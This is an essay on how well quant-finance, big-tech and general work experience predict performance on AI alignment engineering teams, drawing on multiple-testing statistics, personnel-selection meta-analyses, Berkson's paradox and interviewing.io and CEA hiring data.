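The most useful lesson in quant research is probably that a long search easily produces false discoveries. Suppose our applicant has 200 ideas for predicting share prices, all of them worthless. Quants call these signals, but we call them trading signals to distinguish them from the signals on a résumé. She tests each one on past prices, using a threshold that a worthless trading signal has a 5% chance of passing. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 of them will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500, so she is nearly certain to find a trading signal that seems to work. She can then easily think of a reason why it works.

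She can protect herself by setting aside some of the data before she starts and not using it until she has chosen her winners. The ten lucky trading signals have no advantage on these held-out data. Each again has a 5% chance of passing, so on average only half of one survives, and there is about a 39% chance that at least one does. Now suppose she had also tested ten real signals, each so weak that it has only a 50% chance of passing any one test.

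| Stage | Worthless trading signals left | Real trading signals left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 10 | About 5% |
| After the first test | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| After the held-out test | 0.5 | 2.5 | 83% |

The second test makes her list far more reliable, but removes half of the real discoveries from it. She could instead use a single, stricter test by dividing the 5% threshold by 200 (the Bonferroni correction). The chance of even one false discovery would then be only about 5%, but a real trading signal that used to pass half the time would pass only about 3% of the time.

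Cho said that researchers with little data often can't hold much of it back for testing. They guard against false results by testing few ideas, preferably ones they understand. This no longer works with large datasets and complex models, so researchers have to keep the test data strictly separate. Even that can fail in a large firm, where groups may repeat each other's hypotheses, a problem Cho called "kind of scary". If 20 groups each test one worthless idea on the same held-out year, about one will pass by chance at the 5% significance level, and its members may believe they ran a single clean test.

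An alignment team can make the same mistake. For example, an engineer might try 20 training changes, none of which has any effect, on a model that misbehaves on 8% of test prompts. She tests the model on 1,000 fresh prompts before each change and another 1,000 after it. Luck alone will lower the measured misbehavior rate by two percentage points or more in about 5% of these comparisons, so she should expect one of the 20 changes to look like a success. If she cuts each test to 300 prompts to save time, as Perez sometimes would, that share rises to about 20%, and about four changes will seem to work.

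The engineer may not think of them as 20 tests. Over a month she might try several training settings, reword the prompts and adjust the instructions to the model that grades the answers, then write up the combination that gave the best result. Coding agents make this easier to do by accident because they can try so many variations. As in finance, the remedy is to test the chosen combination on data that wasn't used to choose it, in this case other prompts, and to repeat the training run if possible. The engineer has an advantage here because she can usually write more prompts, while a quant can't create another financial crisis like 2008 to test a strategy on.

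A quant ought to be quick to ask how many other things the team tried before this one worked. People also learn to ask this in a good statistics course or an experimental science, so a trading firm on a résumé is far from the only evidence of the habit. But Cho thought that people seem to learn the related habit of keeping research reproducible only through hard experience. If they learn to guard against false discoveries the same way, the applicant's years in the job matter more here than the interviews she passed to get it. A manager could test whether she has learned this by giving her a promising result and seeing what she wants to check.

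### Profit and loss as a grade

Trading ideas eventually make or lose money. Robert Simon, who runs a computational finance degree at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quirk (2026), in *Where Code Meets Capital*, that in finance you can try something and see within seconds if it works. This may be true of very fast trading, but weak or slow strategies take much longer to judge. Quants often describe a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly returns. People agree on what this ratio measures, but a strategy with a ratio of *S* needs about (2/*S*)² years before its average return is two standard errors above zero. That is about two weeks for a ratio of 10, and four years for a ratio of 1.

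Alignment researchers can score experiments, but they have no comparable way to score research directions. Suppose a team spends six months training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and its rate of confident false answers falls from 20% to 5%. The team can confirm the drop with held-out questions, but it can't use them to find out whether it should have worked on detecting sabotage instead, or whether the next model would have improved anyway. Asking experienced researchers may not settle the matter either, given Baig and colleagues' results.

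Quants should therefore transfer most easily to safety problems that already have a metric for success. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents involved such a problem, and the work consisted of trying many methods and working out which improvements were real, which is close to what quants do. A quant's track record is less informative about how well they would do in a job that involves deciding what to measure.

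Quants have to decide where to look for trading signals, which is a form of research taste. Cho gave the example of a pension fund whose trades mostly have little effect on the market. A researcher might suspect that one unusual holding is an exception, and would then have to decide what data could show it and whether the answer would be worth the effort. Some firms give researchers a lot of freedom to make such choices. Panchev, a quant researcher at Susquehanna with a PhD in mathematics, told Physics World that the work there comes close to the freedom academics have to choose their own problems, though he was describing his own employer in a flattering article. Quants also get plenty of practice at abandoning ideas that fail. Minsky observed that most research ideas are bad, and wanted tools that let people try them quickly and discard the failures.

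This reply is right about the part of taste that consists of habits, such as trying a simple version first and dropping an idea when the evidence turns against it, which should be useful in any experimental field. The other part is knowing which questions tend to be productive, and a quant has learned that from years of market results. Minsky said that traders can apply intuitions from one market to another where data are scarce, but that is still a transfer between markets. Quant experience may even be a drawback, because someone used to a clear score may prefer alignment questions that have one and neglect an important question because progress on it is hard to measure.

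A manager who wants evidence of the first part could ask our applicant why she tried an idea she later abandoned, how long she spent on it and what changed her mind. She can answer without revealing a strategy that still makes money. Her answers will also show if her desk head chose all her projects.

### Star analysts who changed banks

Finance offers one good body of evidence on whether people perform as well after changing employers, but it concerns stock analysts rather than quants. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) studied star analysts who moved between firms. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda used data from 1988 to 1996. The companion article, *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), describes 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks over the same years.

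They counted analysts as stars if they appeared in the annual ranking in the magazine *Institutional Investor* in any of the nine years. The magazine asked professional money managers which analysts had been most helpful, and the managers scored them on six criteria, including earnings estimates, stock selection, written reports and how easy they were to reach. It gave more weight to the votes of larger firms and ranked the top four analysts in each industry. Fewer than 5% of American analysts made the list in 1996.

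The analysts performed worse after changing employers. In the 2004 article, Groysberg and colleagues reported that 46% did poorly in the year after a move, and that performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The 2008 study also found an immediate decline that lasted at least five years. The decline was worst for analysts who went to firms with weaker capabilities and for those who moved alone. It lasted only two years for those who moved between equivalent firms, and analysts who went to stronger firms or took teammates with them had no significant decline.

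Luck might explain some of this. People reach the top of a ranking partly by having a good year, so many stars would decline even if they stayed where they were. But analysts who moved to stronger firms should then have declined too, and they showed no significant decline. Only 18% of moves in the 2004 article were from a smaller bank to one of the six biggest, so a modest decline in that group would have been hard to detect. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that part of a star's performance had depended on the firm. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off*, analysts also performed better when they had more high-quality colleagues, and benefited from good salespeople.

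The 20% decline among these analysts is not a forecast of how quants will do in safety work, because the two groups differ. An analyst's rank depended on clients' votes, and a bank with a strong sales force could bring her work to more clients. A quant needs no such votes, so she has less of that kind of support to lose. But the analysts usually kept the same industry, clients and even city when they changed banks, whereas a quant who joins an alignment team changes her subject as well as her employer. The recruits are also a more ordinary group than the top 5% of a profession.

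However, the employer's contribution may be just as large for quants. Cho said that a piece of research that would have taken a week ten years earlier now takes ten minutes with Jane Street's tools, and people who leave can't take those tools with them. The 2004 article also cites research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. A quant's excellent trading record may therefore be partly due to excellent data, tools and colleagues.

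If the analysts' pattern holds outside banking, our applicant's prospects depend partly on which employer she joins. A large lab could give her good infrastructure and experienced colleagues from the start. At a three-person non-profit, she might have to build the infrastructure herself while learning a new subject, and her record would be a weaker guide to her performance. Hiring two people from the same trading desk might help, since analysts who moved with teammates continued to perform well, but those teams kept doing the same job after they moved.

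## What workplace studies say about prior experience

Psychologists have also studied employees more ordinary than the star analysts who changed banks, and have spent decades measuring how well earlier work predicts performance in a new job. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 separate samples. In the 44 samples with data on job performance, which covered 11,785 people, experience gained before joining had a correlation of only 0.06 with later performance. The correlation was 0.11 for performance in training (21 samples, 8,176 people) and 0.00 for turnover (32 samples, 11,676 people). These figures include statistical corrections that usually raise correlations.

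Employers act as if the first figure were much higher. Van Iddekinge's team sampled 115 job adverts on Monster.com and found that 82% required experience or strongly preferred it, he said in a Harvard Business Review interview that BusinessDay republished. Even when the researchers counted only experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations, its correlation with job performance was only 0.07.

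Van Iddekinge and colleagues found two partial exceptions, both in small groups of studies. One was that experience predicted performance better after three months in the job than after two or five years. Van Iddekinge suggested that experienced people may settle in faster, or that managers may rate them more generously at first. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Rothbard and colleagues also found that the advantage of relevant knowledge and skills shrank the longer people stayed at a new firm. A safety organisation that tries people out for three months may therefore see the benefit of experience near its peak and expect too much of it later.

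The other exception is experience with particular tasks, which predicted performance in training. For a pilot or truck driver, this means hours of flying or driving rather than years in the occupation. By the same reasoning, an alignment team should care more about how many experiments on language models, if any, our applicant ran at her company than about the five years she spent there.

None of this evidence is specific to research engineers. The most common jobs in the studies were in policing, firefighting, sales and customer service, and most participants were front-line staff. ScienceForWork's *Recruitment*, a summary of the 2019 findings for employers, reports that experience predicted performance somewhat better in very complex and very simple jobs than in moderately complex ones. If research engineering counts as very complex, the 0.06 correlation may be a little low for it.

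### An older estimate of 0.27

Earlier researchers had found a much stronger relationship. *The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quinones, Ford and Teachout, 2001), a US Air Force report first written in 1994, analysed 44 correlations covering 25,911 people. The average correlation was 0.22, or 0.27 after correcting for unreliable measures of performance.

The two teams counted different things as experience. About 80% of the correlations in the Air Force report measured experience as time, usually in the current job or company. One study compared garment workers' time in their position with their piece-rate wages, and another compared restaurant managers' time in their restaurant with its profits. Van Iddekinge and colleagues explained on a London School of Economics blog that earlier research typically measured this kind of experience, whereas recruiters have to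 judge experience that applicants gained elsewhere.

The distinction matters because a garment worker with six years in the same position has had time to learn that factory's machines. She has also outlasted some slower workers, who have presumably left or lost their jobs. Both make long-serving staff look better, but neither helps a new employer much. Our applicant's five years may be a poor guide to her first year on an alignment team, even if they are a good guide to how she would do in a sixth year at the same company.

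Quinones and colleagues also found that specific measures of experience predicted performance better than general ones. The correlation was 0.41 for experience with a task, 0.27 for experience in a job and 0.16 for experience in an organisation. It was 0.43 when researchers counted how often people had done something. These results agree with the later finding about task-level experience, but only six of the 44 correlations concerned tasks and only five used counts. The tasks were also things like repairing an army vehicle's starter motor, which a mechanic can do hundreds of times and check immediately. An engineer can build up execution skill in a similar way by debugging many training runs, but gets far fewer chances to choose a research question and find out whether it was a good one.

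Experience also correlated more strongly with objective measures such as output or hands-on tests (0.39) than with ratings by supervisors, colleagues or the workers themselves (0.24). One possible reason is that supervisors expect less of newcomers, and so give a struggling newcomer the same rating as an average veteran. An alignment manager might similarly expect more from a hire with five years at a famous company, and rate their work lower than the same work from a recent graduate.

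### Turning correlations into odds

The formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, used earlier for the chance of picking the better of two applicants, also gives the chance that someone in the top half on a signal is in the top half on the job. A chart of applicants' signals against their later performance can be divided into four sections at the two averages. If the signal is worthless, each section contains 25% of the applicants. If signal and performance jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation *r*, the section that is above average on both contains ¼ + arcsin(*r*)/(2π) of them. Half of all applicants have an above-average signal, so doubling that share gives the formula.

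With a correlation of 0.06 between prior experience and job performance, the more experienced of two randomly chosen workers has about a 52% chance of performing better, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The older estimate of 0.27 raises that chance only to 59%.

Employers have better signals than prior experience. *Revisiting the design of selection systems* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares average validities for about two dozen signals. The highest was 0.42, for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers to a common standard. Work-sample tests had a validity of 0.33. Years of experience had a validity of 0.07, almost exactly what Van Iddekinge and colleagues found.

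| Signal | Correlation with job performance | Chance that someone in the top half on the signal is in the top half on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Experience before joining (Van Iddekinge and colleagues) | 0.06 | 52% |
| Unstructured interview (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.19 | 56% |
| Experience, mostly in the current job (Quinones and colleagues) | 0.27 | 59% |
| Work-sample test (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.33 | 61% |
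| Test of job knowledge (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.40 | 63% |
| Structured interview (Sackett and colleagues) | 0.42 | 64% |

The last column may understate the differences, because popular employers hire far fewer than half of their applicants. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants on a signal with a validity of 0.06, its new staff will on average perform about 0.1 standard deviations above the applicant average, or at roughly the 54th percentile. With a validity of 0.42, they will perform about 0.74 standard deviations above it, or at roughly the 77th percentile. An alignment team with hundreds of applicants therefore has a lot to gain from a better signal.

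These are averages over many employers, and predictions may be much more or less accurate at a particular employer. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of validities between 0.18 and 0.66. They suspect some of this spread comes from differences in how carefully employers design their selection methods. They note that measures closely related to the job, such as work samples and tests of job knowledge, tend to predict performance better than general traits do. A former employer's name is only distantly related to the new job, especially if the old job was in another field.

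### Range restriction, and how to overcorrect for it

A widely cited 1998 summary put the validity of work-sample tests at 0.54 and structured interviews at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues got lower figures, partly because they had newer data and partly because they rejected a common way of correcting for range restriction.

Suppose a company gives all its applicants a coding test and hires only those with high scores. The scores of its staff will be close together, and such small differences can't predict much. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.20 among staff, it was probably higher among applicants. The standard correction is

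*R* = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among staff, *R* is the estimate for applicants, and *u* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of staff scores. If applicants' scores were twice as spread out, *u* is 2 and the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.38.

Now suppose a second company gives the same test to staff it hired on other grounds. Because it didn't use the test to turn anyone away, the staff's scores may vary nearly as much as its applicants' would. If the applicants' standard deviation would have been only 10% larger, the correct estimate is 0.22. A researcher who doesn't know this and applies the first company's correction will report 0.38 for the second company too.

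According to Sackett and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses often made this mistake. About 80% of the studies they drew on had tested existing staff, but the corrections were based mostly on studies of applicants, because only those could compare the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among people hired. Sackett and colleagues accept the correction formula but recommend not using it without a sound basis for estimating how restricted the range is, because a small underestimate does less harm than a large overestimate.

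Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can also be serious in studies of existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, if the employer had hired no more than about one applicant in ten, using a method whose results correlated above 0.70 with the test. They thought it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

That answer seems reasonable for the average employer, but a leading AI lab may be an exception. It probably hires well under a tenth of its applicants, and it chooses engineers largely through coding interviews. If it gave the engineers it hired another coding test and found a correlation of 0.1 between their scores and their job performance, that result would be weak evidence about how useful the test would be for choosing among applicants.

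### Peter Norvig's contest winners

Range restriction usually makes a correlation smaller. When an employer hires people for either of two strengths, a useful quality can even look like a weakness among those hired, which is a form of Berkson's paradox.

Suppose 400 people apply to a company. Some have won a programming contest and some have experience with large computer systems, and the two are uncorrelated. On the job, systems experience adds ten points to a person's rating and a contest win adds four. The company hires everyone with at least one of the two.

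| Applicant has | Applicants | Hired | Points added to rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest win and systems experience | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Contest win only | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Systems experience only | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Among the applicants, half of the contest winners have systems experience, and so do half of the others. Among the people hired, half of the winners and all of the others have it, because applicants without a win were hired only if they had systems experience. Selection alone therefore changes the correlation between contest wins and systems experience from 0 among applicants to −0.5 among the people hired.

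The ratings are misleading too. Contest winners on the staff gain nine points on average and their colleagues gain ten, so an analyst with only staff records would conclude that winners are slightly worse employees. Among all applicants, winners would have gained nine points on average and the others five. In this example, a contest win will look harmful among the staff unless it adds more than half as many points as systems experience.

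Something like this may explain a well-known remark by Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google. In a lecture that spread on Twitter in April 2015, he said that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" at Google (quoted in *Berkson's paradox*, 2015, a short essay on the statistics). Norvig suggested that contest winners are used to producing a quick solution and moving on. Many people repeated the remark as a finding about programmers in general.

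A blog post, *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015), tested the selection explanation with simulated applicants. Contest skill had a slight positive correlation with job performance among all applicants. When the simulated company hired perfectly, the correlation among its staff was still positive, at almost 0.2. It became negative when the company gave contest skill too much weight, and positive again when the company gave it less. A negative correlation among Google's staff could therefore have meant that Google relied too heavily on contests, not that it should have avoided contest winners.

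Some evidence suggests that it was. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) recalled being hired as a Google intern after a single phone interview, with a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam, Google's programming contest. Furrow later became Code Jam's engineering lead, and so had a reason to defend contests, but the post also describes problems with the study behind the remark.

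In the mid-2000s, a team at Google built a machine-learning model to find out which features of employees predicted good performance, and participation in contests got a negative score. The model had no feature for contest results, so the winner of a major contest got the same label as someone who had lost in an uncompetitive regional round. Norvig's remark was about winners, but by Furrow's account the data couldn't distinguish them from other contestants. The features also overlapped, which makes the score for any one of them hard to interpret. Furrow had seen a similar model of advertising in which a user and an advertiser both being in Germany seemed to make a click less likely. That could happen because another feature, such as a German word in the advert, already accounted for most of the effect.

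Norvig later expressed regret for the confusion. He said the correlation was real in a small early data set but disappeared when Google gathered more data. He concluded that anyone who examines many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can then make up a story about them. Our quant had the same problem with her 200 worthless trading signals, and Norvig's explanation about hasty contest winners was the made-up story.

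The correction removes the evidence that contest winners did worse, but even if the correlation among Google's staff were zero, contests could still be informative about applicants. In the example with 400 applicants, a contest win worth exactly five points would make no difference to average ratings among the staff but would still be useful to a recruiter. The hasty habits Norvig described might also matter less on an alignment team like Perez's, where speed is more important than polished code.

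*Interviewing* (2010) reproduces an interview from the book *Coders at Work* in which Norvig reported another odd result. Google's interviewers scored candidates from one to four, and among the people it hired, getting the lowest score from one of the interviewers was among the best indicators of later success. This is probably because Google hired such people only if they had greatly impressed the other interviewers, so the result is not a reason to prefer candidates who fail an interview.

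The same could happen with our applicant's lack of safety papers. If an alignment team hires people without publications only when they are outstanding engineers, its unpublished staff may get better ratings than its published staff, which would make publications look like a bad sign.

### Learning at different firms

The workplace studies also measure how much experience people have and what kind, but not how good the employer was, which is what makes our applicant's record interesting. Van Iddekinge pointed out that typical measures, such as years of work or number of jobs, don't show whether someone did well, failed or stagnated. In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), he said employers shouldn't ignore experience, but should find better ways to measure it. A correlation of 0.06 is therefore not an estimate of the predictive value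 of five years at Google. Studies of software engineers' résumés come closer to estimating that, and research on wages shows how much the choice of employer can matter.

Arellano-Bover and Saltiel (2024), in *Differences in On-the-Job Learning across Firms*, used official employment records from the state of Rio de Janeiro for 1994–2010 and the Italian region of Veneto for 1984–2001. They used half of the workers to sort firms into ten classes by how fast wages grew for people who stayed. They used the other half to estimate how much a year in each class of firm added to the wages of people aged 18 to 35, including wages at later employers.

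A year of experience raised wages by an average of 3% in Rio and 2.1% in Veneto. A year in the lowest class of firm added almost nothing, while a year in the top class added 8.8% in Rio and 4.5% in Veneto. Someone with five years at a top-class firm would therefore earn a little over 50% more in Rio, and about 25% more in Veneto, than an otherwise similar person with five years at a firm in the lowest class. Counting only years of experience misses this difference.

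Higher wages don't necessarily mean that people learned more. A firm might reward loyalty, or its employees might use better offers from rivals to bargain. To rule out these explanations, Arellano-Bover and Saltiel looked at people who had lost their jobs when a firm closed or made mass layoffs. These people had no seniority and no current employer to bargain with, yet the benefit of having worked at a top-class firm was nearly the same in their next job. The benefit also persisted when people moved to a new industry and, in Rio, to a new occupation.

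The findings bear on whether good employers select able people or teach them. The estimates control for each person's general ability, so they don't simply reflect top-class firms hiring people who would have earned more anywhere. It is harder to rule out that these firms hire people who learn faster. But the differences between firm classes were similar for workers with high and low underlying skills, and in Rio for those with more and less education, which is easier to explain if the firms themselves matter.

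A manager would still need to know which firms teach their workers the most, and pay was a poor guide to this. How much a firm taught had a correlation of only about 0.18 with how generously it paid, compared with what other firms would pay the same worker. By a rough approximation, a firm in the better-paying half would be in the better-teaching half about 56% of the time. Large firms tended to be better for learning in Rio but not in Veneto. An algorithm that combined pay, size, location, industry and the make-up of the workforce put only 22–23% of firms in the right class out of ten, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

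These results give a manager little reason to infer that an engineer learned a lot at a big-tech company or trading firm because it pays well or is very large. A famous name may be more informative than the Brazilian and Italian records were. Arellano-Bover and Saltiel had no data on firms' productivity or use of technology, and suggested that such data might more accurately identify the firms where people learn a lot. A manager who has worked with a dozen former Google engineers also knows things about Google that aren't in any official database.

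However, what she knows may be true of only part of the company. The study puts each firm in a single class, but a company with thousands of engineers has some teams that train models and others that maintain old billing software. Wages also measure only skills that employers pay for. Most employers have no use for the ability to tell a promising alignment experiment from a pointless one, so a firm could be in the top class without teaching our applicant anything about it.

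## Big-tech employers on engineers' résumés

Data from interviewing.io can measure the value of a famous employer's name more directly than wage records can. Software engineers practise technical interviews anonymously on the company's site, so it can compare their results with their résumés. Such data could bear on three claims: that recruiters read résumés badly, that big-tech experience predicts passing coding interviews, and that it predicts research performance. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, recruiters might misread résumés that contain useful information, and an engineer who passes every coding interview might still choose poor experiments.

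### How well recruiters read résumés

In 2024 interviewing.io and Learning Collider, an academic research lab, asked 76 technical recruiters to judge 30 résumés each from interviewing.io users who were on the job market. For each résumé, the recruiters said whether they would interview the candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of passing a technical interview, with extra pay for accurate predictions. *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?* (Lerner and Bergman) compares nearly 2,200 of these judgments, covering over 1,000 résumés, with whether each engineer had passed their first mock interview on the site.

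The recruiters chose to interview 62% of the candidates, and their choices were right 55% of the time. Lerner reports in *We analyzed 100K technical interviews to see where the best performers work* that about 54% of the site's users pass their interviews. If the same was true in this sample, a recruiter who said yes to everyone would have been right 54% of the time. On that assumption, about 57% of the candidates the recruiters chose had passed, compared with about 49% of those they turned down, so the correlation between being chosen and passing was only 0.08.

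The recruiters' estimates were also far too confident. Candidates they gave a 5% or lower chance of passing passed 47% of the time, and those they gave at least a 95% chance passed 64% of the time. Two recruiters judging the same résumé agreed 64% of the time on whether to interview the candidate. This is only a little more often than the 53% expected by chance if each said yes to a random 62% of candidates (0.62² + 0.38²). Their estimates for the same candidate differed by an average of 41 percentage points.

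Despite this disagreement, recruiters consistently preferred candidates who had worked at a top company. They were 35% more likely to choose these candidates and rated their chance of passing 21% higher. Recruiters mostly explained rejections by pointing to a missing skill, but the best predictor of rejection was the lack of a top company. They spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, which is long enough to notice a famous employer but not to understand what someone did there. Lerner's *Why resume writing is snake oil* describes an engineer whose résumé made his almost three years at Apple hard to notice. After he moved Apple and his current title of machine-learning engineer to the top, he got eight times as many interviews. This is only one case, and he made two changes at once, but it fits the study.

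These results don't show that looking for famous employers is a mistake. Recruiters overestimated FAANG candidates' chance of passing by only four percentage points on average. To tell whether they gave the name too much weight, we would also need their average error for everyone else, which Lerner and Bergman don't report. If recruiters underestimated the others by ten points, for instance, they would have exaggerated the gap between the two groups by 14.

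The 55% also understates what recruiters know about candidates, because one mock interview is a noisy measure of a candidate's skill. Lerner reports in *We built an AI model for eng hiring that outperforms recruiters* that only about a quarter of engineers perform consistently from one interview to the next. Suppose half of the candidates have a 70% chance of passing any given interview and the other half have a 40% chance. A recruiter who knew which group each candidate was in would still predict a single result correctly only 65% of the time.

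Résumés contain some information that recruiters fail to use. Lerner and Bergman trained two standard machine-learning models to predict interview results from years of experience, race, gender, and whether the candidate had worked at a top company or attended a top-ten school. Both models predicted new candidates' results more accurately than the recruiters had. The models may have done better largely because they give the same answer each time they are given the same facts, while the 76 recruiters disagreed with one another.

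In an earlier experiment that Lerner ran alone, engineering hiring managers showed no sign of judging résumés better than recruiters. The experiment, described in *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, had 152 recruiters and engineers make 716 judgments of 51 résumés, and they were right 53% of the time. Hiring managers were right 48% of the time, though the differences between groups were not significant. Lerner considered 64% of the résumés to belong to strong engineers, based on knowledge of their interviews and, often, their later work, so saying yes to every résumé would have beaten all the groups. Recruiters tended to do better on candidates from top companies.

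Our applicant's résumé may be easier to judge than most because she has five years of experience. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on ordinary facts about candidates and roles, then tested how often it ranked someone who passed a final interview above someone who failed. It did so 62% of the time for junior roles and 78% for more senior ones. Some of that accuracy may come from the facts about roles, since some roles are harder to get than others. Adding results from an AI-conducted interview raised the figures to 79% and 86%.

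Aka and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some recruiters saw only résumés and a keyword score, while others also saw a report on each candidate's AI interview. Hiring managers, who didn't know which recruiters had picked whom, passed 29% of the candidates shortlisted without the report and 46% of those shortlisted with it. The difference has a standard error of 8.5 points, so its true size is uncertain. Two of the four researchers work for the company that sells the AI interviews, and the experiment covered only junior roles. But the result supports the view that recruiters choose better when they have evidence of what candidates can do.

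### What a top company predicts about coding interviews

Lerner has long argued against judging engineers by pedigree, but some of interviewing.io's own data show that engineers' employers are related to their interview performance. *Lessons from 3,000 technical interviews* compared engineers' average technical scores with six facts about their backgrounds. Three were significantly related to the scores: working at a top company, attending a top computer science school, and taking online courses from Udacity or Coursera. Years of experience, a master's degree and founding a start-up were not. In the later analysis of 100,000 interviews, engineers from the ten companies with the highest pass rates did significantly better than those from other companies. Lerner included only companies with at least 50 employees on the site, and the order within the top ten was mostly noise.

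Lerner attributes the effect of having worked at a top company to selection, since engineers there have already passed at least one demanding set of interviews. The lack of any relationship with years of experience fits this explanation, as does Lerner's remark that people get rusty at interviews while working.

Preparation seems to matter at least as much as the employer. The online courses had a larger effect than a top company or school, and many of them taught algorithms, which the interview questions test. Lerner also reports that, on average, users' chances of passing real interviews double after five mock interviews, regardless of where they work. People who complete five may be unusually determined, so practice may not explain the whole increase. But five hours of practice can't make someone twice as good an engineer, so much of what these interviews measure is probably interviewing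 skill.

*Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) reviews research in which developers complain that interview questions have little to do with their work and that performing in front of an observer makes them anxious. It gives the example of Max Howell, who wrote Homebrew, a tool that over 90% of Google's engineers used. Google turned him down after he failed to invert a binary tree on a whiteboard. Someone can therefore fail one of these interviews after building software that the interviewer's colleagues rely on, though a single rejection doesn't show that the interviews are useless.

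### Hiring without résumés

From 2016 to 2022, interviewing.io also let its best performers book anonymous interviews with employers. An engineer from the employer conducted its usual technical phone interview without seeing a résumé, and the candidate revealed their identity only if both sides wanted to continue. Lerner reports in *For six years, we ran the largest blind eng hiring experiment* that the site hosted about 10,000 of these interviews. Of the users who got offers from top-tier companies, 46% had neither a top school nor a top company on their résumé. Many had previously applied to the same company and been rejected at the résumé stage, one of them three times.

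These cases are good evidence that résumé screening rejects people who can pass the interviews, but weak evidence that a famous employer predicts nothing. As with Anthropic's "about half", we don't know how many people with and without a famous employer tried. About 60% of the site's users work at FAANG or similar companies. If 600 of 1,000 users had a famous employer, and 100 of the 1,000 got offers in Lerner's proportions, at most 54 of the 600 would have succeeded (9%), against roughly 46 of the other 400 (11.5%). Taken literally, that would mean a famous employer was a slight disadvantage. But an engineer at Google can usually get interviews without help, so the people from famous companies who used the service may not have been typical of their colleagues.

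It is also unclear how many people the 46% describes. Lerner writes that the site placed thousands of engineers over the six years. However, *interviewing.io* (Azoulay, Reavis and King, 2023), a teaching case from MIT's business school, reports that nearly 100 people had been hired through the site's introductions by early 2020. Hundreds more had found jobs by other routes after practising on the site, and Lerner may be counting people like them. The case describes 40% of the hires as "nontraditional", but it uses that term for women, people of colour and people from working-class backgrounds, so it doesn't confirm the 46%.

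Lerner says that people without famous names on their résumés performed as well as their colleagues or better, but gives no figures for performance and doesn't say how it was measured. Lerner also calls performance reviews and promotion histories notoriously hard to get, and treats interview results as the next best thing. Lerner is more specific in claiming that these hires were twice as likely to accept an offer and stayed 15% longer. Those figures are useful to an employer, but people with fewer alternatives also accept more offers and stay longer, however well they work.

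Even if the two groups did perform equally well, both had already passed the same tests. According to Azoulay and colleagues, engineers had to score in the top 10% in at least two practice interviews to get an introduction, and then they had to satisfy the employer. Equal performance among engineers selected this way would suggest that a famous employer on a résumé adds little predictive value once an engineer has good interview results. An alignment team could use that finding if it were solid, but would still need a way to decide whom to interview.

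The company has a financial interest in these conclusions because it sells an alternative to résumés. Before the pandemic, a typical customer paid about $150,000 a year for ten interviews a month with engineers the site had already tested. The company paused this business in 2022 and is now relaunching it, along with a model that predicts from a LinkedIn profile whether an engineer will pass technical interviews. Lerner invites employers to sign up for both in posts about anonymous hiring. In one of those posts, Lerner also says that pedigree "conclusively" doesn't predict performance, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about top companies. But Lerner published that finding and admitted that it contradicted earlier posts, so the company has not simply hidden inconvenient results.

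### A hiring round with 85 applicants

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement, has published hiring data that include the applicants it rejected. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's Full-Stack Engineer* (AK. and Ben_West, 2022), a post on the movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, analyses a search for someone to work on both a website's interface and the software behind it. Of the 85 applicants, 48 passed CEA's first review, and 45 of those passed a screening interview. Ten then withdrew, and eight of the remaining 35 passed a trial task. After an on-site stage, CEA made three offers.

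AK. and Ben_West used logistic regression to estimate how each of six factors changes the odds of passing when the others are held constant. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. An odds ratio of 2 means the factor doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Factor | First sift | Screening interview | Trial task |
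|---|---|---|---|
| Worked at a FAANG company (7 people) | 1.92 (0.37–14.55) | 2.44 (0.46–18.88) | 2.04 (0.09–20.83) |
| "Senior" in a job title (17 people) | 2.23 (0.70–7.99) | 2.63 (0.82–9.53) | 0.81 (0.04–7.19) |
| "Manager" in a job title (14 people) | 0.50 (0.14–1.67) | 0.44 (0.12–1.48) | 0.90 (0.04–7.09) |
| Each year of experience | 1.01 (0.95–1.08) | 1.01 (0.95–1.08) | 0.90 (0.74–1.03) |
| Each typo in the application | 0.93 (0.66–1.31) | 0.99 (0.70–1.43) | 0.90 (0.41–1.50) |
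| Each step up in degree | 1.10 (0.52–2.36) | 0.85 (0.39–1.80) | 0.82 (0.19–2.85) |

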